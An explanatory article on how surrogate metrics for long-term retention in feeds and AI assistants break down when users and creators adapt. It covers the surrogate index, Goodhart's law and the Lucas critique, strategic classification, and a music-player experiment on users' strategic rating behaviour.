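# How users and content creators adapt to deployed metrics, and what this does to surrogates for long-term outcomes

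## What a surrogate metric assumes about the people it measures

A surrogate is a short-term measurement that stands in for a long-term outcome nobody can observe in time. The idea comes from medicine, where a cancer trial may track tumour size because survival takes years to observe, and economists have since used it to study job training and schooling. Online services use surrogates constantly. A company that changes its feed wants to know whether people will still be using the service in six months, but usually has to decide within a week or two whether to keep the change. So it looks at interaction signals, which are records of what people do with the service, such as clicks, likes, viewing time, rephrased questions and return visits.

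Suppose a team tunes a feed or an AI assistant on signals from seven days of use, but its aim is to raise the share of users who are still active at six months. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop of experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities, treats almost exactly this as the standard problem in the field. It adds that chatbots may pose a similar problem, where the team tweaks the language model or its instructions instead of changing the ranking.

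Using a surrogate metric assumes that a user who clicks and comes back after a change is about as likely to stay as a user who did the same before it. Statisticians have worked out fairly precisely what this assumption requires.

### The surrogate index

No single seven-day signal is likely to capture everything that matters for retention, so analysts combine several. Write $S$ for a user's signals, $X$ for covariates (traits that the change cannot affect, such as country or age of account), and $Y$ for the outcome, here 1 if the user is active at six months and 0 if not. The surrogate index is the expected outcome among past users with the same signals and covariates:

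$$h(s,x) = E[\,Y \mid S=s,\ X=x,\ \text{past data}\,]$$

The team fits $h$ on people whose seven days were long enough ago that their six-month outcome is already known. Any regression method will do.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out how to use this function in an experiment. There are two datasets. The past data contain $S$, $X$ and $Y$, but say nothing about the new change. In the experiment the team gives some users the change ($W=1$) and others the old version ($W=0$) at random, records $S$ and $X$, and stops long before $Y$ exists. It then computes $h$ for every person in the experiment, which amounts to filling in the missing outcome with a prediction, and compares the averages of the two groups:

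$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,W_i=1} h(S_i,X_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,W_i=0} h(S_i,X_i)$$

When $h$ is linear, the estimate is a simple multiplication. If each extra active day in the first week was associated with two more percentage points of retention in the past data, and the change adds half an active day, the estimated long-term effect is one percentage point.

Athey and colleagues tried the method on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s for which they already had nine years of results. In Riverside county, the programme raised employment by 6.4 percentage points, averaged over all 36 quarters. Using an index fitted on three other sites and only the first six quarters after people entered the trial, they estimated an effect of 6.1 points. The effect in those six quarters alone was 11.7 points, which overstates the long-term effect because the programme's early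 effect faded.

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) re-examined 200 of Netflix's tests of personalisation algorithms, comparing an index built from 14 days of data with the effect measured directly over 63 days. The statistical conclusions agreed about 95% of the time. The index caught only 65% of the changes that the longer measurement would have approved, but it never approved a change that the longer measurement showed to be significantly harmful. Both studies somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, since the long-run average that the index predicts includes the early period used to build the index, and 63 days is much shorter than six months. Still, surrogates often work in ordinary use, so someone who suspects that a deployed one has become unreliable needs to explain what changed.

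### What has to be true

Random assignment makes the comparison of signals between the two groups fair. Getting from signals to the outcome takes two further assumptions.

Surrogacy is the assumption that the change affects the outcome only through the signals. In symbols,

$$W \perp Y \mid S, X \quad \text{in the experiment.}$$

Using seven-day signals as a surrogate means assuming that, once you know a user's signals and covariates, also knowing which version of the feed they had wouldn't help you predict whether they will still be a user in six months. The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed this condition for clinical trials in 1989.

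Comparability is the assumption that the relationship learned from past data still holds. With $G$ marking whether a person belongs to the past data or to the experiment,

$$G \perp Y \mid S, X.$$

A user in the experiment then has the same chance of staying as a past user with the same signals and covariates. Athey and colleagues note that earlier work on surrogates relied on this assumption without stating it. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026), a paper on inferring long-term effects from a company's stock of experiments, describes both conditions as claims of invariance. Surrogacy means the link between short-term and long-term outcomes is the same for treated and untreated users, and comparability means it is the same in old and new data. If both hold, $h$ gives the right expected outcome in either arm, so the difference in mean $h$ between the arms equals the long-term effect.

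Surrogacy fails if the change affects the outcome in a way that the signals miss. Smaller school classes, for instance, may raise later earnings through non-cognitive skills that test scores do not capture. Surrogacy can also fail, less obviously, when something unmeasured affects both the signals and the outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) gives the example of free time on a subscription streaming service. People with a lot of free time watch more this week and are also more likely to keep paying. If two users have the same high viewing time but only one needed a push from the new algorithm to reach it, that user probably has less free time and is less likely to stay. The same viewing time therefore predicts different retention in the two arms of the experiment, even though the algorithm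 affects retention only through viewing time.

Bibaut and colleagues expect estimates that ignore this to be too high and, in bad cases, to have the wrong sign. For example, a change might greatly increase viewing among people who were never going to cancel while slightly reducing it among people who were close to cancelling. Average viewing then goes up while retention goes down, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

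The team can't check these assumptions with the data it has. Athey and colleagues prove that in the two-dataset setting the assumptions jointly have no testable implications. Testing them requires long-term outcomes for people who received the change, and the team used a surrogate to avoid waiting for those outcomes.

Theory does at least show where the errors will be large. Let $\delta(s,x)$ be the gap between the true expected outcome today and the one in the past data, for a user with signals $s$ and covariates $x$. For a randomised experiment in which surrogacy holds, a formula in Athey and colleagues' paper reduces to

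$$\text{true effect} - \text{estimate} \;=\; E[\delta(S,X)\mid W=1]\;-\;E[\delta(S,X)\mid W=0].$$

If a rival service launches and everyone's retention drops by two points regardless of their signals, the two terms cancel. The team's forecast of the level of retention is off, but its estimate of the effect is unaffected. The estimate also stays roughly right if the change hardly moves the signals, because both groups then have nearly the same mix of signals and nearly the same average gap. It becomes unreliable when the gap varies with the signal and the change shifts people's signals a lot, which is roughly what happens when a team optimises hard for a metric.

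### From grading a change to optimising for it

So far the index only grades a change that somebody has already thought of. The team in the running case goes further and tunes the system to make the index as high as possible. Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, show when this is safe. Call a policy $\pi$ any rule that picks an action for each kind of user, say which version of the feed they see or what discount they get. Let $V(\pi)$ be the average long-term outcome under that policy and $\tilde V(\pi)$ the average index. Given random assignment, surrogacy and comparability,

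$$\tilde V(\pi) = V(\pi) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi,$$

and therefore the policy with the highest index is also the policy with the best outcome. The last step needs no machinery, since two functions that agree everywhere have their maximum in the same place.

Choosing between actions doesn't require the index to match the true outcome exactly. Yang and colleagues replace surrogacy and comparability with a weaker condition, sign preservation, which requires that whenever one action beats another on the index for some type of user, it also beats it on the true outcome. Suppose a new feed raises retention by five points according to the index, but the true gain is one point. The estimate is badly off, but the decision is still right. If the true effect is minus one point, the decision is wrong, and the loss is whatever the better action would have gained for the users concerned.

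They applied the method to discounts for digital subscribers at *The Boston Globe*, using six months of revenue and reading behaviour to predict revenue over three years. A policy learned from the index did about as well as one learned from the real long-term outcomes, and they estimate that the approach brought in 4 to 5 million dollars over three years. Sigerson and colleagues point out that the comparison between the two policies had low statistical power. The first discount arrived by email, and presumably few subscribers knew that their reading habits affected who got an offer, so they had little reason to read differently.

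The guarantee covers every policy only if the assumptions still hold under the policy the team deploys. Yang and colleagues give an example of how they might fail. Without any intervention, perhaps only very dedicated subscribers read certain sections of the newspaper. If some action got less dedicated subscribers to read those sections too, an index fitted on the old data would score them as if they were very dedicated.

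### Splitting the signal from the outcome

It helps to write down what can change once a policy is live. For users with covariates $x$, the joint distribution of signals and outcome under policy $\pi$ splits into two factors:

$$P_\pi(s,y\mid x) \;=\; P_\pi(s\mid x)\;\cdot\;P_\pi(y\mid s,x)$$

The factor $P_\pi(s\mid x)$ describes how often each pattern of signals occurs. The factor $P_\pi(y\mid s,x)$ describes the distribution of long-term outcomes among people who show a given pattern. The mean of this distribution at each value of the surrogate is the surrogate-outcome relationship. The index $h$ is that relationship as it was in the past.

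The index remains valid when $P(s\mid x)$ shifts, because it is designed to translate such shifts into predicted outcomes. If more users show the signals that go with staying, and those signals still go with staying, retention rises as predicted. The new signals do have to fall within the range of the old data. If no past user asked the assistant forty questions a day, $h$'s predictions for users who do are guesses. A shift in $P(y\mid s,x)$ does harm the index, because $h$ then describes a relationship between signals and outcomes that no longer holds.

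Raising the signal without raising the outcome always produces the harmful kind of shift. For example, suppose there are 100 similar users and one signal, whether they come back on day seven.

| | Came back on day seven | Did not come back | Active at six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 users, of whom 24 stay (60%) | 60 users, of whom 12 stay (20%) | 36 |
| After | 70 users, of whom 30 stay (43%) | 30 users, of whom 6 stay (20%) | 36 |

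In the second row, 30 users who would have stayed away on day seven come back, and nothing else about them changes. An index fitted on the first row predicts $0.6\times70 + 0.2\times30 = 48$ users at six months, but the true number is still 36. Overall retention is a weighted average of the two percentages, so if more people move into the 60% group while the total stays at 36, at least one of the percentages has to change.

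Suppose instead that the 30 users come back because the assistant has become more useful to them, and that 60% of them stay. Then 48 users are active at six months, and the index is exactly right. The first case is usually called gaming, which is effort that raises the metric without improving the outcome it stands for. The second is usually called improvement, which is effort that raises the metric by improving that outcome. The two cases look identical on day seven because both show 70 returns.

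A short-term signal can stop tracking the long-term outcome if it is only a symptom of what drives that outcome. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026) model short-term measurements as noisy readings of an unobserved state, and that state, rather than the measurements, carries the effect on later engagement or spending. Satisfaction with the assistant could be such a state. Raising satisfaction will increase return visits, but many other things increase them too.

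This is also the argument for using several signals at once. Athey and colleagues compare an informative advertisement with a clickbait one. In data from informative advertisements, clicks correlate with purchases. Clickbait draws clicks from people with no interest in the product, so an index that relies on clicks alone will overrate the clickbait. Adding time spent on the seller's website removes some of the error, as long as whatever inflates the clicks doesn't also inflate the time.

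### When the system changes and when people change

The percentages in the table can shift for two different reasons. A participant in the industry workshop described one of them. In past experiments, activity at 7 days is correlated with activity at 60 days. A team then tries to raise 7-day activity by sending people a notification every seven days, and activity rises on day seven because the notification arrives that day.

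Users open notifications about as often as before, but the system now uses them to produce day-seven visits in a way that was rare in the past data. The old link between a day-seven visit and a long stay therefore doesn't apply to these visits. This failure is learner-driven, whether the learner is an optimisation algorithm or a group of engineers with a quarterly target. Clickbait is another example, at least the first time people encounter it.

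In the other case, people themselves behave differently because the metric is now used to make decisions. A user might notice that lingering on one video fills the feed with more of the same, and start scrolling quickly past things they like. A creator whose income depends on day-seven returns might split a story in two and post the halves a week apart. Adaptation is any change in user or creator behaviour caused by deploying a metric, whether deliberate or not. A strategic response is an adaptation that someone chooses to get a better result from the system. Computer scientists study decision rules that prompt such responses under the name of strategic classification.

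Both kinds of failure alter $P(y\mid s,x)$ and look the same on a dashboard, but they call for different precautions. A six-month randomised trial of the weekly notifications should expose the problem there, because people in the trial react to a notification much as everyone else will later. The same trial can miss adaptation, because users need time to work out what their clicks do, and a creator has little reason to recut a video for a rule that governs one per cent of the audience. After a full launch, everyone has adapted, including the control group of the next experiment, so the two arms may match each other while both differ from the data used to build $h$.

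The remedies differ too. A team can address learner-driven failure by adding signals or by barring the system from certain ways of raising the metric. But when people are responding to the metric, each added signal also gives them something new to respond to. The boundary isn't always sharp. Users who get a notification every week for a year may well start to mute the notifications, which turns a learner-driven problem into a people-driven one.

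### Campbell, Goodhart and Lucas

The American psychologist Donald Campbell described the people-driven kind of failure in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a version of which he had presented at a conference in Hungary in 1974. He wrote that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more likely the indicator is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Later writers quote this as a single Campbell's law, but Campbell spoke of two laws.

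Campbell's example of police clearance rates, the proportion of crimes that a department solves, shows how pressure to improve a metric can corrupt both the metric and the process it measures. Officers under pressure to raise the rate could make it inaccurate by not recording a complaint until they had solved the case. They could also raise it through plea bargaining. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, whose research Campbell drew on, believed that many of these confessions were false. This practice distorts justice itself, since the people who confess to the most crimes get the lightest punishment.

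The second row of the table shows corruption of the indicator. Returns rise from 40 to 70, retention stays at 36, and the relationship between them weakens. The operator is badly informed, but users are no worse off than before. If the process is distorted, retention falls too. For example, creators might put into day-seven returns the effort that used to go into whatever kept people around for half a year, so that only 30 users stay. $P(y\mid s,x)$ changes in both cases, so checking only whether the signal still predicts the outcome will reveal a problem but not which of the two it is. Telling them apart requires comparing $P(y\mid x)$, which leaves out the signal, with what it would have been if the metric had never gone live.

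Campbell also came close to stating comparability in plain words. In an experiment in Texarkana, private contractors taught children who had fallen behind, for fees that depended on the children's gains in test scores. The contractors turned out to be teaching the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell commented that such tests may well be good indicators under normal teaching aimed at general competence, but that they lose this value once the score becomes the goal. An index fitted on normal teaching would therefore be valid for normal teaching but not for the contractors' teaching. By Campbell's own account, the evidence for the two laws was mostly anecdotal, and it doesn't show how quickly or how far an indicator loses its value.

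Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique make different claims in their original texts, though people often treat them as the same thing. In *Whither Now?*, the economist Charles Goodhart (1997) recalls his law as a "jocular footnote" to a 1975 conference paper. The Bank of England had found a stable relationship between the demand for money, incomes and interest rates, and relied on it when lifting direct controls on lending in 1971. The relationship broke down within a couple of years, which led Goodhart to write that a statistical regularity collapses when a government relies on it for control. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that such a regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions in place at the time of the data. Goodhart's law is therefore an observation about regularities under control, and doesn't include an account of who breaks them or how.

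Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* supplied a mechanism in 1976. The parameters of an economic model summarise people's decision rules, and those rules depend on what people expect from policy, so a new policy changes the parameters. Lucas was explicit that the problem is the change in the true structure, however good the estimates are. A good record of short-term forecasts is therefore no evidence that a model can evaluate a new policy. For the feed, this means that a team could fit $h$ perfectly, on unlimited data, and still find it wrong after launch. This can happen even if nobody cheats or cares about the metric. A user who clicks more warily after seeing how the feed responds to clicks is making sensible choices under a new rule. Work on performative prediction treats this dependence more generally, by studying models whose deployment changes the data they are meant to predict.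 Campbell's subject is narrower, since it requires that people have a stake in the number, but only Campbell's version includes damage to what the number was supposed to track.

In Goodhart's episode, the relationship for broad money, which counts interest-bearing deposits, failed after the reform gave banks a reason to bid against each other for those deposits. The relationship for M1, a narrower measure, held up through the same years.

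## Working out who will respond to a metric and what it costs them

Before deploying a metric, a team can ask who will have a reason to act in ways that move it, as the banks had with broad money, and how much money or effort that will take. Strategic classification reduces these questions to a small calculation.

### Publishing a rule and waiting for the response

Much of the early work was about spam. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) describes an email provider that commits to a filter and spammers who then rewrite their messages to get past it. Spammers don't need to see the filter's code, because they can send test messages and watch what gets through. Rewriting can cost them money, because a message that has lost its link or sales pitch earns less. Their interests conflict with the provider's but aren't exactly opposed to them. Spammers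 want profit and don't care about the provider's error rate as such, so planning for the most damaging possible response is often too pessimistic.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, put the idea into the form that most later work uses. Their opening example is the number of books in a home, which correlates strongly with how well children do at school. If a school selected pupils on that number, parents could fill an attic with books nobody reads. In general, a designer publishes a rule $f$, and a person with features $x$ then moves to whatever features $x'$ give the best result after costs:

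$$x' = \arg\max_{z}\;\big[\,b\,f(z) - c(x,z)\,\big]$$

Here $f(z)$ is 1 if the rule accepts someone with features $z$ and 0 if it doesn't, $b$ is what acceptance is worth, and $c(x,z)$ is the cost of getting from $x$ to $z$. The designer wants decisions to be correct for people's original features. For a metric, $x$ stands for the signals someone would produce if nobody acted on them, and $x'$ for the signals the service records.

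Suppose a platform pays creators $1 for each video that scores at least 60, and the videos that keep viewers subscribed are the ones that would reach 60 without tricks. Creators can use tricks to raise a video's score for 5 cents a point. They will spend up to $1 to earn the payment, which buys 20 points, so every video that would score at least 40 without tricks passes. This assumes that creators still use tricks at exactly 40, where they only break even.

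Nobody adds more points than they need, so every video whose score is raised ends up at exactly 60. The recorded scores therefore pile up at 60, with none between 40 and 60. If videos are spread evenly from 0 to 100, those in the pile are worth about 50 on average, and an index fitted before the bonus existed will overrate them. A pile just above a cut-off with a gap just below it is worth looking for in real data, though people who misjudge the cut-off will blur the pattern.

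Raising the bar to 80 restores the original selection, since tricks can lift a video worth 60 to 80 but not one worth 59. But creators whose videos are truly worth between 60 and 80 must now pay for the points they lack. A creator whose video is worth 70 pays 50 cents, and one whose video is worth 60 pays the whole dollar. If videos are spread evenly, creators spend the same total on tricks as before, but the money now comes from those who deserved the bonus instead of those who didn't.

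*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden as the average cost that qualified people must bear to get accepted. In the example, this burden rises from zero to 25 cents. The paper proves that, when reaching a better predicted outcome always costs more, any rule that is more accurate than the original bar also imposes a higher burden. A designer can set the bar anywhere between 60 and 80, depending on how much the burden matters.

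The repair is easy to compute when costs are separable, which roughly means that each set of features can be given a number, and moving from one set to another costs the difference between their numbers. Hardt and colleagues show that the designer then only has to choose the right cut-off on that number. With unrestricted costs, even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable (NP-hard). *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this difficulty to finding a rule that is only the best among similar rules. In practice, the model is more useful for checking a proposed rule than for finding an ideal one.

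### Unequal costs

Suppose some creators pay 5 cents a point and others pay 10 cents, perhaps because the first group has editors and a marketing budget. A dollar then buys 20 points for the first group and 10 for the second.

| Bar | Passes at 5 cents a point | Passes at 10 cents a point | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | From 40 | From 50 | Unqualified videos pass in both groups |
| 70 | From 50 | From 60 | Unqualified videos from 50 to 60 pass in the low-cost group |
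| 75 | From 55 | From 65 | Unqualified low-cost videos pass and qualified high-cost videos fail |
| 80 | From 60 | From 70 | Qualified videos from 60 to 70 fail in the high-cost group |

No single threshold classifies both groups correctly. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) proves this for a more general model and notes that the positive result from Hardt and colleagues doesn't carry over to it. Separate thresholds would work, but a designer often can't see which group someone belongs to, or can't legally use that information.

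Hu and colleagues show that subsidising the high-cost group can leave both groups worse off. In the example, suppose the platform had set the bar at 70 so as not to turn away anyone qualified. If it then halves the high-cost group's costs, everyone pays 5 cents a point, and the platform can raise the bar to 80 and select perfectly. The platform gains from this, but no creator does. To pass, a creator with a 65 now pays 75 cents, up from 50 in the subsidised group and 25 in the low-cost group.

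Many metrics have no threshold. A creator who earns money per view gains from every extra view. If each point is worth $b$ and moving by $m$ points costs $\tfrac{k}{2}m^2$, the creator stops at $m=b/k$. When $k$ is the same for everyone, all scores rise by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, and refitting the index corrects the forecast. When $k$ varies, the score partly measures how easily each person can move it, which may be unrelated to the outcome. Milli and colleagues mention that wealthy people can buy followers or likes while others have to build them up slowly. A designer therefore needs to know both the average cost and how much it varies.

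### Gaming, improvement and causes

In the bonus example all the effort goes into tricks. If creators could raise the score only by making videos that people were glad to have watched, the platform would want them to respond. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, measure the difference by the change in the average outcome:

$$I(f) = E[\,Y \text{ after people respond to } f\,] - E[\,Y\,]$$

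By this definition, a rule encourages improvement if $I(f)$ is positive, and gaming otherwise. Since $I(f)$ is an average, it can be positive even when many people game the rule.

Their running example is a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing builds skill, applicants who do more of it to get hired become better engineers. But if skilled engineers just happen to contribute more, the extra effort improves applicants' applications without making them more skilled. Past data could show the same correlation in both cases, so the company can't tell them apart from the correlation alone.

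A metric can improve an outcome even if it rewards only a symptom of that outcome, as an example from Miller and colleagues shows. Let $X$ cause the outcome $Y$ and $Y$ cause $Z$, and let the rule reward only $Z$. The cost of changing $X$ and $Z$ together includes a cross term $C_{XZ}\,a_X a_Z$, where $a_X$ and $a_Z$ are the sizes of the two changes. If the cross term is negative, making both changes together costs less than making them separately, so people who want a higher $Z$ raise $X$ as well, and the outcome improves by $I(f) = -C_{XZ}$ under their scaling. Return visits to a feed are also mostly a symptom. Paying creators for them will produce better videos or cliffhangers, depending on which brings people back at a lower cost to the creator.

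Miller and colleagues prove that telling the two kinds of response apart requires causal knowledge. Suppose a procedure always finds a rule that encourages improvement, or reports that none exists. It could be applied to two causally linked variables, with one treated as the outcome and costs set so that people can change only the other. If the procedure finds a rule, the changeable variable must be a cause of the outcome. If it reports that none exists, the outcome must be a cause of the changeable variable. Repeating this for each linked pair would recover the direction of every causal link. Observational data generally can't reveal these directions, so the procedure must rely on some other source of causal information.

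Despite the proof, the information can sometimes be obtained. *Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) describes earlier methods that get it by deploying a series of rules and watching the responses, or by treating past published rules as natural experiments. Those methods cover only regression. A platform that can run experiments can get the information more easily than a school or a lender, but it still has to wait for the long-term outcome.

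### When people want the rule to be right

Creators want a high score whether or not they deserve it, while viewers often just want accurate recommendations. In *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022) study people who adjust their features to get a correct prediction. They define incentives as aligned if some rule makes no more errors on the adjusted features than the best possible rule makes on the original ones.

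A test of this used ratings of coats by 290 people. Simulated users each remembered a few coats they had liked or disliked, and changed their profile so that the recommender would have correctly predicted their opinion of those coats. A recommender trained to account for such changes was up to 6.4% more accurate than one trained in the standard way, and most of the gain came with only 12 remembered coats per user. Even the standard recommender did better when users adjusted their profiles, because the recommender has data on many people but each user knows their own tastes, so the adjustments add information the system lacked. It also helped when users judged the fit of their profile by the same measure of error as the system, which is a reason for a service to explain how it interprets people's signals.

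The responses in that test followed a formula, so it shows what could happen with cooperative users but provides little evidence of how common they are. A cooperative user who starts to press "like" only to steer the feed gives the recommender better information about their taste, but their likes no longer have the same relationship to six-month retention as the absent-minded likes in the past data. The team therefore has to refit the surrogate index, even though likes have become more informative about taste.

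### People who don't know the rule

So far we have assumed that everyone knows the rule exactly. Podimata (2025) notes in the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* that people seldom do, and that researchers have not agreed on a standard model of partial knowledge. In one line of work, people infer the rule from what happened to their peers, so well-connected groups respond sooner and more accurately. Milli and colleagues cite self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to share ways of gaming Amazon's book recommendations.

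Creators respond less to a metric they know little about, but harm can still result. A creator who thinks the bar is 55 raises a video's score to 55 and still fails. Worse, if the platform raises the bar to 80 before creators know about it, it rejects every qualified video that scores between 60 and 80. Milli and colleagues suggest raising the bar gradually as knowledge spreads.

Hiding the rule is a remedy with several drawbacks, one of which is that it can make people's responses harder to predict. Podimata's survey describes work on the "price of opacity", the extra prediction error when people respond to a guess about the rule instead of the rule itself. This extra error can be positive because a designer can anticipate an informed response more easily than a confused one. Other studies in the survey find that methods built for perfectly rational people break down easily when people are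 only roughly rational.

### Who adjusts faster

The bar of 80 works because the designer commits to it and lets everyone else react. Many systems are never designed this way and are just refit to recent data.

Imagine that the platform refits the bar every night and, unrealistically, learns at once which videos keep viewers subscribed. With the bar at 60, the videos clustered at 60 are all unqualified, so the refit puts the bar just above them. Creators buy another point, and the bar rises again. It stops at 70, where half the videos in the cluster deserve the bonus and excluding them all would no longer reduce errors. Unqualified videos from 50 to 60 still get the bonus, while the burden on qualified creators averages about 6 cents instead of 25. Milli and colleagues prove a general version, in which there is a range of bars at which neither side has a reason to change its behavior, and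 a designer who commits in advance sets the bar at the top of that range.

On real platforms, creators may adapt more slowly than the recommender but much faster than the index that links clicks to six-month retention. A recommender may retrain on clicks every day, faster than most people change their habits. The index can't reflect a new response until at least six months later, and a creator can rework a channel several times in that period.

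If people adjust slowly and the system retrains quickly, the roles are effectively reversed, with the population moving first and the model responding to the data it gets. A large group's data can then affect the model, although one person's hardly does.

### Acting together

Zhu, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2025), in *Look-Ahead Reasoning on Learning Platforms*, ask whether people can do better by thinking about the next model instead of the current one. A job applicant might avoid a popular keyword, expecting it to lose value once everybody uses it. Someone who reacts to the current model is a level-1 thinker, someone who expects everyone else to do that is level-2, and so on. If people don't react too sharply to changes in the model, retraining settles at the same point whatever the mix of levels. Deeper thinkers make it settle sooner, but they end up no better off than anyone else.

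Research on algorithmic collective action studies groups of people who agree to change their data so that a system learns what they want it to learn. For example, if a model is trained to predict ratings, a group that cares only about the predictions can move them towards its goal by changing the ratings it submits, which no member could do alone.

How much a group gains by coordinating depends on how its goal relates to the system's. Zhu and colleagues prove that coordination brings nothing when the two goals are identical, because selfish behaviour is already best for the group, or when they are exactly opposed, because the group loses as much by steering the model as it gains. Coordination helps between these extremes, where fitting the data also moves the model in the group's direction.

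Bigger groups aren't always more effective. In simulations with credit data and directly opposed goals, members did best when the group was tiny, because the model barely changed in response to them. In another simulation, where the group wanted to move the model to a particular target, a strategy designed for 30% of the population overshot when more people joined. So someone judging a metric may need to pay more attention to a small organised group than its share of the data suggests. A fan club or a creators' union could be such a group, and it already has a way to tell its members what to do.

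### An inventory of responders

The theory is better developed than the evidence. Podimata writes that the field still needs a concrete application to test its methods on, and lists whether users of recommender systems behave strategically at all among the questions to settle first. So a team can't get the answers from a model, but it can ask the same questions about each of its signals: who can change it, what they gain, what it costs them, how they find out about it, how fast they react, and whether the long-term outcome changes too.

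The list should also include changes that nobody plans. In the formula at the start of this section, people choose $x'$, but much of what users do isn't chosen in that sense. Someone may open an app out of habit long after it has stopped being useful, or start ignoring notifications after a few months. People also leave, which only a few recent models allow for. Suppose 80 users click 10 times a week and 20 users click 5 times, for an average of 9. If the 20 get fed up and leave, the average rises to 10 even though there are a fifth fewer users.

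The entries below are first guesses for the feed and the assistant tuned on seven-day signals. A team would replace them with its own evidence.

| Signal | Who moves it, and how | Gain | Cost | How they learn | Speed | Does six-month retention move too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | Creators buy them | Reach, pay | A little money | Other creators | Days | No |
| Likes | Users like things to steer the feed | A feed closer to their taste | One tap | Watching the feed change | Weeks | Up, if the feed really improves |
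| Viewing time | Creators stretch videos | Reach, pay | Editing time, annoyed viewers | Their own statistics | Weeks | Possibly down |
| Return on day seven | Creators split a story in two | Pay tied to returns | Almost nothing | Published pay rules | Next upload | Little |
| Return on day seven | Users form a habit | None they sought | Unnoticed | No learning needed | Months | Up for a while, then uncertain |
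| Rephrased questions | Users get better at wording requests | Faster answers | Practice | Trial and error | Weeks to months | Perhaps up, with no change in the assistant |
| Opened notifications | Users tire of them | Fewer interruptions | None | No learning needed | Months | Possibly down |
| Clicks per active user | Dissatisfied users leave | Time, or a better service | Losing what they liked | Their own experience | Any time | Down, while the average may rise |

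The most worrying rows, including bought likes and split stories, are those where the gain clearly exceeds the money or effort required and retention stays flat or falls. A row that requires a lot of money or effort can still matter if a few people need much less, so it helps to write down the lowest amount next to the typical one.

Costs are probably the easiest part of this analysis to check before launch. A team can pay a few creators to raise the score by any means they like, then record what the creators did and how long it took. The figures needn't be exact. In a test on review spam from the Brazilian social network Apontador, Hardt and colleagues found that a classifier designed to anticipate gaming beat a standard one, even when their cost estimates were well off and there was only a little gaming.

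## How users change their clicks, likes and viewing

Most of the evidence so far suggests that strategic behaviour by users is fairly common, though this evidence consists mainly of a few surveys and one laboratory experiment. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), a paper on open research problems, predicts that such behaviour will be "relatively limited" and often friendly, such as supporting a favourite creator. Users do have less reason than creators to game a metric, since a creator can earn money from it, while a viewer who likes a video they didn't enjoy gets at most a slightly better feed.

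### Naive and strategic users

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, model a person and a platform that interact many times. At each step the platform shows an item $Z$, and the person responds with some behaviour $B$, such as a click or ten seconds of viewing, which gives them a payoff $U(Z,B)$. The platform uses the response to update its picture of the person and chooses the next item accordingly. A naive user does whatever is best right now:

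$$B = \arg\max_{b}\; U(Z,b)$$

The recommendation algorithm doesn't appear in this formula, so a naive user reacts to a given video in the same way whichever algorithm served it. A strategic user thinks about which recommendations each way of behaving will bring in the long run. Slightly simplified, they choose the way of behaving $q$ that solves

$$\max_{q}\; E_{Z\sim r(q)}\big[\,U(Z,B)\,\big]\;-\;\lambda\, d(q,\,q_{\text{naive}})$$

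where $r(q)$ is the mix of items the platform settles on for someone who behaves like $q$, $d$ measures how far $q$ departs from naive behaviour, and $\lambda$ is the cost of departing from it. The mix $r(q)$ depends on the algorithm, and so does the best $q$.

Their main example is a film service, to which we add illustrative numbers. The service has ten horror films and ten comedies, and a user likes eight of the horror films and two of the comedies. It can classify users only as people who watch horror, comedy or anything. A naive user clicks on every film they like, including the two comedies, so the service puts them in the "anything" group and splits their feed evenly between the genres. They then like 50% of what they see. A strategic user with the same taste ignores the two comedies, gets a feed that is almost all horror, and likes about 80% of it.

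On a service that made a separate prediction for each film, the same person could click on the two comedies without making the feed worse. The data would show a pure horror fan on one service and someone with broader taste on the other. A surrogate index can still work when users are strategic, as long as they keep the same strategy. It becomes less reliable when a change to the system, or to what people believe about it, gives them a reason to switch.

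### An experiment with a music player

On a real service, it is hard to separate taste from strategy because people's behaviour affects what they see next. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, avoided this problem by building a music player that picked songs at random from a bank of 196 chart songs, whatever participants did. Systematic differences between groups could therefore only come from what the researchers had told them.

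They recruited 750 people online and analysed 657, after dropping those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or produced extreme values. A random half read that they were testing an algorithm for music discovery and would get personal recommendations at the end. The other half read that the study was about what music people like in general. Everyone then listened for five minutes, behaving as they would on Spotify or a similar service.

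Before a second five-minute session, the researchers also randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. One group read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes. Another read that it would give more weight to dwell time, meaning how long they spent on each song. The third group got no new information.

People who believed that likes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who believed that dwell time mattered. After adjusting for behaviour in the first session, telling people that likes mattered increased the number of songs they rated by 2.9 relative to giving no information, and telling them that dwell time mattered reduced it by 3.0.

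The promise of personal recommendations also led people to give 3.6 more ratings, skip 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and listen for less time per song. The researchers think these participants gave up some enjoyment to get through more songs and teach the algorithm more, as the strategic user in the model would.

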